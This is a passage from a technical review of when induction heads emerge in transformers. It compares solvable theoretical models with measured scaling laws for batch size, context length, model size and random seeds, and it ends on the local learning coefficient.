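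Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with eight parameters plus a set of preferences for relative positions. Two numbers dominate the transition, and they again play the roles of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. On the plateau they grow at steady rates:

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{dt} \approx \frac{I \ln S}{3S}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_1}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3S}$$

The constants $I$ and $F$ depend on the statistics of the chains. Both are positive, so the plateau tilts slightly toward the induction circuit and is not an exact saddle point. The tilt for $\theta_1$ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the token it has just left, which makes the previous token worth attending to. The tilt for $\theta_2$ adds up over the sequence. Position $i$ contributes about $1/i$, so the total is roughly $\ln S$.

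Matching grows faster and sets the length of the wait, which is of order $S/\ln S$. If the model trains on its predictions at every position, as language models do, the short contexts early in each sequence shorten the wait to about $2S/(\ln S)^2$. Doubling $S$ from 256 to 512 would multiply the wait by about 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, compared with four under the law of Muşat and colleagues.

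The difference probably comes from how often tokens repeat. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, only one earlier pair matches the query, so a longer context adds only distractions. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a longer context also contains more copies of the current token. Ordinary text has both common words that recur often and names that appear only once or twice, so neither law obviously applies to it.

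Gibson and colleagues tested their account by redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence at random, which removes the tilt for $\theta_1$. As they had predicted, $\theta_1$ then grew quadratically with time instead of linearly. The law for $S$ held in their reduced model and in fuller transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent. With more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings, training showed effects that the theory doesn't capture.

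A longer context does not always mean a longer wait. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured plateaus in transformers trained to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. Context length affected the length of the plateau most. The number of rules, the number of colors and other features mattered mostly when they made the task so hard that the model was still on the plateau after 10,000 updates. But showing the model more steps of the automaton, which also lengthens the context, did not always lengthen the plateau.

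The solvable models predict trends in small transformers much better than they predict exponents. Longer contexts usually delay the drop and repetition usually brings it forward, but the measured exponent for context length ranges from 0.29 to 2.25 across the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues alone. A numerical forecast requires measuring the exponents in the setting of interest, as Aoyama and colleagues did for natural text.

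## Do the timing formulas hold for models trained on text?

In models trained on text, induction heads form at fairly regular times, but a longer context makes them form after fewer updates, the opposite of what most of the solvable models predict. Aoyama and colleagues found this by fitting a formula with two inputs, batch size and context length, which researchers choose before training.

### The batch-and-context law

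Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) first reported the formula in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, which relied mainly on two-layer models. A 2026 revision added deeper ones. The full set covers three sizes of GPT-2 model, with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and 2, 12 and 24 layers respectively, each trained on a billion tokens. Training every combination of settings would have taken too much compute, so for the smallest size they varied $B$ from 4 to 512 with $C$ fixed at 1,024, and $C$ from 4 to 2,048 with $B$ fixed at 16. They trained the two larger sizes in seven settings each.

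As the onset, they took the first bend in the segmented fit to the highest prefix-matching score of any head. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens the score never rose above chance. More than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so there is almost nothing to copy. Leaving out those three runs and adding six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, gave 35 models. Least squares on the logarithms then gave the number of updates $U$ before onset:

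$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

Multiplying by $BC$ converts this into tokens:

$$\text{tokens} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context cuts updates by 35% but raises tokens by 30%. The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, and model size was not a significant predictor.

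With $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the law predicts onset at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Pythia used $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, for which the law predicts onset at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Pythia should need about a seventh of the updates but 18 times the tokens.

Aoyama and Wilcox earlier reported emergence at 64 million tokens for a GPT-2 with $B = 4$ and at about 2 billion for Pythia. These counts are about 3.3 and 2.6 times what the law predicts. Some delay is expected, because Aoyama and Wilcox dated emergence by the first checkpoint past a threshold, which comes after the bend. The law is closer on the ratio between the two models, predicting that Pythia needs 43 times as many tokens as the GPT-2 model, compared with about 33 times in the reported counts.

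### Pythia was not a test

The agreement with Pythia is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six Pythia models were included in the fit. They also share the same $B$ and $C$, so without a term for model size they amount to one setting measured six times. That setting is far from most of the others, so it strongly affects the fitted line.

The observed onset is imprecise too. The Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) have checkpoints at updates 256, 512 and 1,000 in this part of training. The predicted onset, update 390, falls between the first two, or between 537 million and 1.07 billion tokens. A fitted bend can fall anywhere in that gap, but the data can't distinguish an onset at update 300 from one at update 500.

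Aoyama and colleagues tested the law by cross-validation, fitting it to 28 of the 35 models, predicting the other seven, and repeating this until every model had been held out once. The $R^2$ on the held-out models ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the law can fill in gaps between the settings they tried. It is much weaker evidence that the law would hold for a new family of models, because predictions for Pythia models would come from a fit that included other Pythia models, unless all six fell into the same group of seven.

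### A bend in the power law

Under a power law, every doubling has the same proportional effect. Aoyama and colleagues trained models in six settings with three seeds each, and the averages suggest that the effect weakens with successive doublings. The table converts their mean log onsets into updates and tokens and compares them with the law.

| $B$ | $C$ | Observed updates | Predicted updates | Observed tokens |
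|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

Each doubling of context length from 64 to 256 cut the number of updates by about 42%, but the doubling from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only 11%. Batch size shows the same pattern, with a cut of about 33% per doubling from 16 to 128 but only 8% from 128 to 512. The law fits a straight line to these curves, so it is close on average, but its error for individual settings can be up to about a third in either direction.

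The figures for large batches are rough. In the 2025 version of the study, checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million tokens of training. If the spacing was the same here, the onset at $B = 128$ could be well above or below 127 million tokens.

The bend also helps explain why the exponents depend on which runs are fitted. The 2025 version gave −0.51 for batch size and −0.56 for context length, which Aoyama and colleagues rounded to −0.5 to write the law as $U = 750{,}000/\sqrt{BC}$. Fitting the six settings above gives −0.47 and −0.59. Including more large batches should give a weaker average effect of batch size, and the revised exponent of −0.37 is consistent with that.

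### Derived and measured exponents

The next table compares the effect of doubling the context in theory, in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and in models trained on text. For the two derived results, the table assumes that gradient-flow time is proportional to the number of updates. The token column assumes a fixed batch size, so doubling the context doubles the tokens processed per update.

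| Setting | Wait grows as | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit with one matching pair, derived by Muşat and colleagues | $N^2$ | × 4 | × 8 |
| Transformers on associative recall, measured by Zucchet and colleagues | $N^{2.25}$ | × 4.8 | × 9.5 |
| Markov chains with ten tokens, derived by Gibson and colleagues | $S/\ln S$ to $S/(\ln S)^2$ | × 1.6 to 1.8 | × 3.2 to 3.6 |
| Language models on text, measured by Aoyama and colleagues | $C^{-0.62}$ | × 0.65 | × 1.3 |

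When onset is measured in tokens, a longer context requires more data in all four results. But changing the unit doesn't remove the difference between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 8. Changing how onset is defined doesn't remove it either, because using accuracy or the mean rank of the correct token gives factors between 0.58 and 0.72 in updates.

Doubling the context length $C$ changes more in text than in the artificial tasks, which makes the comparison less direct. In the tasks of Muşat and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues, the model learns from only one query per sequence, however long the sequence is. A language model predicts every token, so doubling $C$ doubles the number of predictions used in each update, just as doubling $B$ does.

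Longer passages also contain more to copy. Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in CC-100, the web text they used to train their models. Multiplying their averages gives about 1.2% of tokens completing a repeated pair when $C$ is 64, and 6.3% when $C$ is 1,024. So each update at the longer length contains 16 times as many tokens, and each token is about five times as likely to complete a repeated pair.

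If the heads formed after a fixed number of repeated pairs, the model with the long context would reach the onset in about 1/80 as many updates as the model with the short context. It took about 1/6 as many. By the onset, the short-context model had seen roughly 250,000 repeated pairs and the long-context model 3.3 million, so each pair contributed much less in the longer context. Harder retrieval could explain this, and so could diminishing returns from adding predictions to an update.

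Doubling $C$ while halving $B$ keeps the number of tokens per update fixed. The law then predicts 16% fewer updates, since $2^{0.37-0.62} \approx 0.84$, which would mean that longer contexts help even with the same amount of text per update. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the gap between the two exponents, which was only 0.05 in the 2025 version. Part of the gap may exist only because the fit includes batches so large that the effect of $B$ had already faded.

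A direct experiment suggests that extra repetition has little effect on when induction heads emerge. Aoyama and colleagues kept $B$ and $C$ fixed and varied the share of training passages that contained any repeated pair. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, but they did not emerge earlier or later. Repetition did speed up emergence in the associative recall runs of Zucchet and colleagues, but those runs added copies of the relevant pair within a context rather than changing how many passages contained repetition. Still, gradient flow would predict that less repetition causes a delay in both cases, because passages with nothing to copy add little to the gradient that builds the circuit.

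In further runs with $B = 128$ and contexts from 64 to 4,096, Aoyama and colleagues saw the onset come later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, until the difficulty outweighs the benefits. If so, the law holds only before that point, and the context exponent then changes to the sign the solvable models predict. They stress that this is only a plausible account, and that it is unclear whether the reversal occurs in other settings.

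### Where the batch size enters

Theories based on the population loss predict the same number of updates at every batch size. In the table of six settings, however, the runs with $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$ needed about four times as many updates as those with $B = 512$.

The gradient on a batch is the population gradient plus sampling noise, whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the noise at $B = 512$ is less than a fifth of the noise at $B = 16$. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient itself, enlarging the batch further barely improves an update. Aoyama and colleagues use this idea, known as the critical batch size, to explain why the effect of $B$ fades above about 128.

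A rough calculation predicts how the wait should scale with batch size $B$ for an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. While noise dominates, that estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. The useful part of the gradient doesn't depend on $B$, so useful progress per update is proportional to $\sqrt{B}$, and the wait should scale as $B^{-0.5}$. When the noise becomes negligible, the wait should stop depending on $B$, so the exponent should approach zero. The averages in the table imply an exponent of about −0.58 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 and −0.13 between 128 and 512. These values are compatible with the argument, but three points can't confirm it.

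Noise matters less in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, where training curves with batches of 32 stayed close to the gradient-flow prediction. Every sequence in that model's training data contains the pattern it has to learn. In ordinary text, copying doesn't help predict most tokens, and the gradients from those tokens probably obscure the gradients from the rest until the batch is large.

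This affects how to interpret the conflicting results on context length, because the solvable models describe training without sampling noise and are therefore tested most fairly with large batches. Most of the evidence for the negative context exponent comes from runs with $B = 16$, where a longer context also reduces the noise. The reversal at long contexts appeared with $B = 128$, which is closer to the conditions the theory assumes. Runs that varied only the context length at $B = 512$ or above, with enough training and closely spaced checkpoints, would be a better test than any existing comparison.

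An onset after fewer updates doesn't mean a better final model. All these runs used the same number of tokens, so runs with larger batches made fewer updates in total. When Aoyama and colleagues plotted final validation loss against onset, the points formed a V, with higher losses at both the early and late ends.

### What the text must contain

The law gives a date even when no induction heads form. For $B = 16$ and $C = 16$ it predicts an onset at 9 million tokens, but the score was still no better than chance after a billion. To find out what the data must contain, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities:

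- **Frequency** is the share of tokens in a context that have already occurred in it.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is also the same as before.

"The cat sat. The cat sat" has seven tokens, counting the full stop. Three of them are repeats, so the frequency is 3/7. Two of the three, "The" and "cat", are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 2/3.

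They built artificial text in which they could set both quantities. They counted which tokens follow which in CC-100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and used these counts to generate sequences of 64 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, the generator repeated earlier tokens and their followers at the chosen rates. Training one model for each of 60 combinations revealed a clear boundary. Induction heads formed only if the reliability was above about

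$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If only the number of repeated pairs mattered, the exponent would be −1, because that number depends on frequency times reliability. The actual boundary is much flatter, so reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, 5% of tokens begin a repeated pair, and heads form because reliability exceeds the required 0.37. Swapping the two values gives the same number of repeated pairs, but no heads form because reliability is now 0.1, below the required 0.20. This is probably because a head that copied after every repeat would be right half the time in the first dataset but only a tenth of the time in the second.

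Aoyama and colleagues also measured both quantities in natural text, so their data can be used to check whether this boundary predicts if a given body of text will produce induction heads. The table uses their averages for CC-100 and for the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, both split into tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer.

| Text | $C$ | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required by the boundary |
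|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

By this test, CC-100 should not produce induction heads at either length, yet models trained on it formed them at both. The averages probably hide important variation between tokens. Every token in the artificial text follows the same repetition rates, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this simulates language fairly. In real text, a surname may follow the same first name every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing. A model can learn to copy from the reliable cases even if the average is low. The boundary shows that frequency and reliability both matter, but its numbers don't apply to natural text.

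In a last set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the natural statistics entirely with sequences generated from Markov chains. They varied whether a token affects which token comes next, whether tokens fall into categories with similar followers, and how unequal the token frequencies are. They combined these properties with three levels of repetition.

With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no heads formed in any dataset. With both at 0.9, heads formed in every dataset where tokens affected their successors. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one dataset, which had all three features of language: dependence between neighboring tokens, categories, and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Categories and a Zipfian distribution therefore seem to matter only when repetition is barely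 sufficient for heads to form.

The need for dependence between neighboring tokens is less certain, because it appears only when heads are measured by their prefix-matching score. When the training data lacked that dependence but was highly repetitive, models still learned to complete repeated sequences, and some heads strongly promoted the right token despite low prefix-matching scores. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these heads may use another mechanism, which we would miss if we dated emergence by prefix matching.

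### A fitted regularity for one circuit

The law has no term for the training text, which should affect when in-context learning emerges. The Pile, for example, is far more repetitive than CC-100. Pythia and the GPT-2 runs differ in training text as well as in $B$ and $C$, so the fitted exponents may partly reflect the difference in text.

The law also has no term for the learning rate. In gradient flow, halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates before any event. Aoyama and colleagues used a rate of 0.0005 in all their runs, so the constant $e^{13.26}$ includes whatever effect that choice had. Biderman and colleagues varied the rate across the Pythia models, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Under gradient flow, this would mean an eightfold difference in updates if nothing else changed, but the law gives the same date for all the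 Pythia models.

The law therefore describes well when one circuit forms under similar training recipes, but no solvable model has yet explained it. A derivation would have to start from the statistics of the text, the gradient noise and the optimizer, and produce the exponents −0.37 and −0.62, or better, the curves they approximate. For a run with $B = 64$ and $C = 512$ and otherwise similar settings, the law predicts onset at about 2,600 updates, or 84 million tokens, which is accurate enough to decide when to save checkpoints more frequently.

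## Do larger models and different random seeds learn at the same time?

The batch-and-context law predicts the same onset for any model size and seed, and the data of Aoyama and colleagues seem to justify this. When they added model size to the regression, they estimated that a model ten times larger forms induction heads after 0.6% fewer updates, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% fewer to 33% more. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the onset was between 2% and 16%, depending on batch size and context length.

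*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani et al.) found instead that models acquire abilities at random points in training. Larger models acquire them earlier on average, and some small models never do. This disagreement needs an explanation because both studies include Pythia models and concern copying from the context.

### One prompt, fifty models

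Baherwani and colleagues examined ten seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They represented each ability by a single prompt with one correct continuation.

| Task | Prompt | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token | "9" |
| In-context repetition | A text that contains "attention" and later breaks off after "atten" | "tion" |
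| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence in which John gives something to Mary, cut off before the second "Mary" | "Mary" |

They counted an ability as having emerged if the correct token was the model's most probable next token at the final checkpoint. They dated its emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint where this was true and the checkpoint before it.

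All ten seeds learned the copying prompt at 160 and 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not learned it when training ended after 143,000 updates. Even small models learned in-context repetition fairly early, but models the size of the smallest GPT-2 often did not learn indirect object identification. On every task, larger models learned earlier on average.

The advantage of size may be larger than these averages suggest. The averages leave out seeds that never succeed, so they understate how long small models take to learn. Pythia's larger models also trained with smaller learning rates, which would have delayed their learning under gradient flow.

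### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what changed when an ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention weights.
2. They ran it through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's attention weights with the recorded ones. The values that the head moves stayed as they were.
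3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, and then replaced the attention weights of the top 16 together.

Before ranking the heads, the researchers discarded those that had merely shifted more attention to the first token of the prompt, which is common in trained heads and carries little information.

Replacing the 16 attention patterns recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from almost uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, the two parts of an induction circuit. The earlier model could evidently use the right information once its heads attended to it. But a head's attention weights also depend on the embeddings and earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show that the head's own query and key weights formed last.

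### Sparse patterns and the number of heads

In ordinary text no one knows the correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks where it is known. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit encodes whether the sum of three fixed input bits is odd or even. The loss fell in steps as the model learned one output bit after another. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times, although the task was the same.

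The number of relevant bits strongly affected the difficulty. With 8 input bits, a one-layer model could learn the task regardless of how many mattered. With 16, learning was hardest when about half mattered. With 32, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 updates unless the output depended on a single bit or on all of them. This fits the idea of a search, since there are 70 ways to choose four bits out of eight, 12,870 to choose eight out of 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 out of 32.

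In Baherwani and colleagues' cellular automata, each new cell depends on only three neighboring cells in the previous row. Yet with 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 updates. When they biased attention toward the correct cells, an intervention they adapted from Gopalani and Hu, the plateau shrank to about 100 updates at every row length.

Adding heads lowered the final loss in both tasks. A model with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned the bit task quickly but learned the automata more slowly, where each head has to carry more information. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that heads learn independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn a useful pattern early. Extra layers did not help in the bit task, which models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 updates.

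It is unclear how far this applies to induction heads. In these tasks the relevant positions are fixed, whereas an induction head has to find a token by its content. In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, which required a search by content, extra heads slightly delayed learning.

### Late or never

When the wait before in-context learning emerges varies widely between seeds, only some runs will learn within a fixed training budget. For example, if the waits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to a million updates, about 58% of the runs will have learned by update 143,000. If a larger model cuts every wait to a tenth, all of them will have learned by then. Shorter waits can therefore explain both an earlier average emergence and a higher success rate.

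Zhao, Qin and colleagues documented such splits with far more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As the networks grew wider, the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seed.

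They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one near zero accuracy and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around or above 25%. The loss on the exam questions showed the same split, while the distribution of general training loss across runs had a single smooth peak.

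These results describe how runs end, not when an ability appears, and some of the failures were more than delays. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer models ended up following the correct rule on new sentences, but some always followed the simpler one. More training might never change such a run, because the simpler rule already fits its training data.

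### What the seeds have in common

The Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained 45 new models, nine for each of the five sizes. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the makeup of the batches, so these runs can't separate the two effects. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has also released versions of the 160-million-parameter model that differ only in their initial weights.

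Using largely the same runs, van der Wal and colleagues concluded that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage across model sizes and seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve around update 1,000 at every size. Agreement between seeds on individual answers also peaked around then, at about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000 and stayed there. Only two runs stood out in final accuracy from others of their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models that had sudden spikes in training loss.

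"Consistent" is a loose term here. To support it, van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of specialized heads formed in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens, or roughly between updates 1,000 and 5,000. Because that range is fivefold, model size could still substantially affect when the heads form.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. The strongest previous-token head appeared at around update 1,000 in all of them. A curve that depended only on the number of updates explained 95% of the variation across all runs and checkpoints. But this attention rose earlier and more steeply in larger models, and peaked higher.

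In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott followed nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints, looking for heads that help separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" just before it. In the main training run, the strongest of these heads was largely a previous-token head. When they changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mostly to "of".

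The largest changes in attention came between updates 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, likewise found that six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model all learned to retrieve a code word from the context, each with a different set of heads. The seed seems to have much more effect on which heads produce these early abilities than on when the abilities start to appear.

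### Why the two findings differ

The most convincing explanation is that the two studies date different events. Aoyama and colleagues measure when a head that copies arbitrary tokens forms, averaging over many tokens. Baherwani and colleagues measure when a model succeeds on one prompt, which may require more than a working induction circuit.

Their own results support this. Both the copying prompt and the repetition prompt can be solved by an induction circuit, but the two abilities did not emerge together. In a separate experiment, they trained models with 160 million parameters on a different dataset for 5,000 updates, by which time induction heads have usually formed. In-context repetition emerged, but copying did not emerge in any run. They suspect that the change of dataset was responsible, but it is also possible that the copying prompt needs a stronger circuit, or one that the model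 has learned to apply to that kind of text.

The same model also learned different copying prompts at different times. For a typical pair of prompts, the two sets of 16 important heads shared about 23% of their combined members, compared with 5% by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model learns the copying procedure once but learns to apply it to different prompts at different times. All ten of the largest models solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying prompt in this comparison. Some of the apparent randomness between seeds may therefore come from the choice of prompt.

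Estimates of when a model learns something don't have to be erratic, however, even when they rely on a single token. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) compared five training runs and found that sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent between them.

They measured loss, whereas Baherwani and colleagues counted success only when the model ranked the right token first, a criterion that could exaggerate small differences. Suppose forming induction heads raises the right token's logit by 3, relative to its strongest rival, within a few hundred updates. In one seed the rival starts 2.5 ahead, so the right token takes the lead during that rise. In another the rival starts 3.5 ahead, and slower learning has to make up the last 0.5. If slower learning adds 0.1 every 5,000 updates, the second seed succeeds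 25,000 updates later, although its induction heads formed at the same time.

This can't be the whole explanation. The probability of the right token typically stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, whereas slow progress toward a threshold would have raised it gradually. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated their regression with top-token accuracy and again found no significant effect of model size.

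Checkpoint spacing can hide or exaggerate differences in when early abilities appear. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the method of Baherwani and colleagues dates any change between the first two to update 756 and any change between the last two to update 1,500. Seeds that learned at updates 520 and 990 would seem simultaneous, and seeds that learned at 990 and 1,010 would seem to differ by a factor of two. Rivière and Trott's nine seeds all changed most within a single such interval. Later in training, checkpoints 1,000 updates apart are close enough to distinguish an ability that appears at update 40,000 from one that appears at 80,000, so the spacing can't create a large spread there.

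The range of sizes also differs. Aoyama and colleagues' regression excludes the Pythia models with 14 and 31 million parameters, where failures were more likely. Their own smallest model has 50 million parameters, but about 39 million of these are token embeddings, and its vectors have 768 dimensions, so parameter count may be a poor measure of how easily a model learns an attention pattern. Their confidence interval also does not rule out a moderate effect of size, such as the earlier onset that Trott found.

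These findings suggest that the basic circuit forms within a narrow window, perhaps somewhat earlier in larger models, and that abilities which depend on more than this circuit vary much more in when they appear. Size may also matter more late in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, report that the predictions of models trained from different seeds become more alike again in later stages. This happens faster in larger models and never happens in the smaller ones.

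### How much spread the escape laws allow

A random seed can affect a solvable model through its initial weights. Under the two laws for linear attention, halving the size of these weights adds a constant to the wait when keys and queries are merged, but doubles the wait when they are separate. The table uses the formulas and the four eigenvalues from the earlier example and gives waits in units of $\tau$.

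| Starting size | Merged (logarithmic law) | Separate (inverse law) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20.8 | 313 |
| 0.01 | 24.5 | 625 |
| 0.005 | 28.2 | 1,250 |

How much the wait differs between seeds depends on how much the starting signal varies. Suppose that only one direction in the initial weights helps the circuit, and that the weights' component along it is drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. Ignoring the sign, the middle half of the seeds would then have signals that differ by up to a factor of 3.6. Their waits would also differ by up to a factor of 3.6 under the inverse law, but only by up to 1.3 under the logarithmic law with a typical signal of 0.01.

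The onsets that Aoyama and colleagues measured vary even less. At the largest standard deviation they found, 16%, the middle half of the seeds would span a factor of about 1.2. Real transformers have the separate keys and queries that produce the inverse law, yet this narrow spread is easier to reconcile with the logarithmic law, or with theories in which the weights start at zero, such as that of Muşat and colleagues. In those theories the wait depends only on the data, so it is the same for every seed.

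The learning times in Baherwani and colleagues' runs vary widely, which looks more like the inverse law, but this is weak evidence. Neither study measured the starting signal, and seeds also change the order of the data, which affects training through noise that gradient flow leaves out. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the spread across seeds was about 15% in the two settings with the fewest tokens per update and 2–8% in the other four. Noise would produce this pattern, but three seeds per setting are too few to be sure.

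Baherwani and colleagues deliberately changed the starting weights of some models by training them on nested brackets or cellular automata before text. In-context repetition then emerged earlier, even counting the tokens from this earlier training, but pattern completion did not consistently do so. Both laws predict that learning emerges sooner when the starting signal is stronger, so telling them apart would require varying the signal by known amounts.

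Neither law includes the number of heads or layers, so predicting an effect of model size requires a further assumption. According to Rivière and Trott, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smallest Pythia model. If each head's starting signal were an independent normal draw and the strongest head determined the wait, the strongest signal would average about 1.5 times as large in the bigger model. The wait would then be about a third shorter under the inverse law and only slightly shorter under the logarithmic one. But this calculation assumes that any single head would suffice, while an induction circuit needs two suitable heads in different layers. It also doesn't account for the effect of adding layers.

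The laws also can't account for runs that never succeed. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, training from small nonzero weights always leaves the plateau eventually, so a run fails only if training stops too soon. That might describe the small Pythia models that had not learned to copy after 143,000 updates, but not the grammar models that settled on the wrong rule or Reddy's networks that got stuck in a worse solution. To predict how often runs get stuck, a theory needs a loss surface with more than one place where training can settle, and a way to calculate how many seeds end up in each.

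## Do the parts of the circuit form in the predicted order?

Researchers can also test whether a theory of emergence predicts the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form. This order doesn't depend on the unit of time. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the output weight ($\theta_3$) passes the threshold of 1/2 first, followed by matching ($\theta_2$) and then previous-token attention ($\theta_1$). Reddy's three-parameter model has the same sequence of gradients, and in the model of Gibson and colleagues, matching also grows faster than previous-token attention.

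Matching can start first because an untrained first layer already copies a little of each item to its label. With uniform attention, each position receives the average of itself and all earlier positions. The first item in the context makes up half of the average at its own label, in position 2, but only a quarter at the next label, in position 4. Each item therefore contributes more to its own label than to any later one, and the second layer can begin to use this difference.

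### The local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed record of this order in a model trained on text. It divides training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss $L$, and let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $L(w^*)+\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, so does this volume, and the LLC is the exponent that describes how fast:

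$$V(\delta) \approx c\,\delta^{\,\mathrm{LLC}}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed range has length $2\sqrt{\delta}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With loss $w^4$, the length is $2\delta^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights in use, with weights that barely affect the loss near the minimum counting for less. It does not depend on the steepness of a quadratic loss, so $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$.

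Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from the weights at a checkpoint and take many small steps, each combining a gradient step, random noise and a pull back toward the start. This draws weights with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it stays near $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

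$$\widehat{\mathrm{LLC}} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

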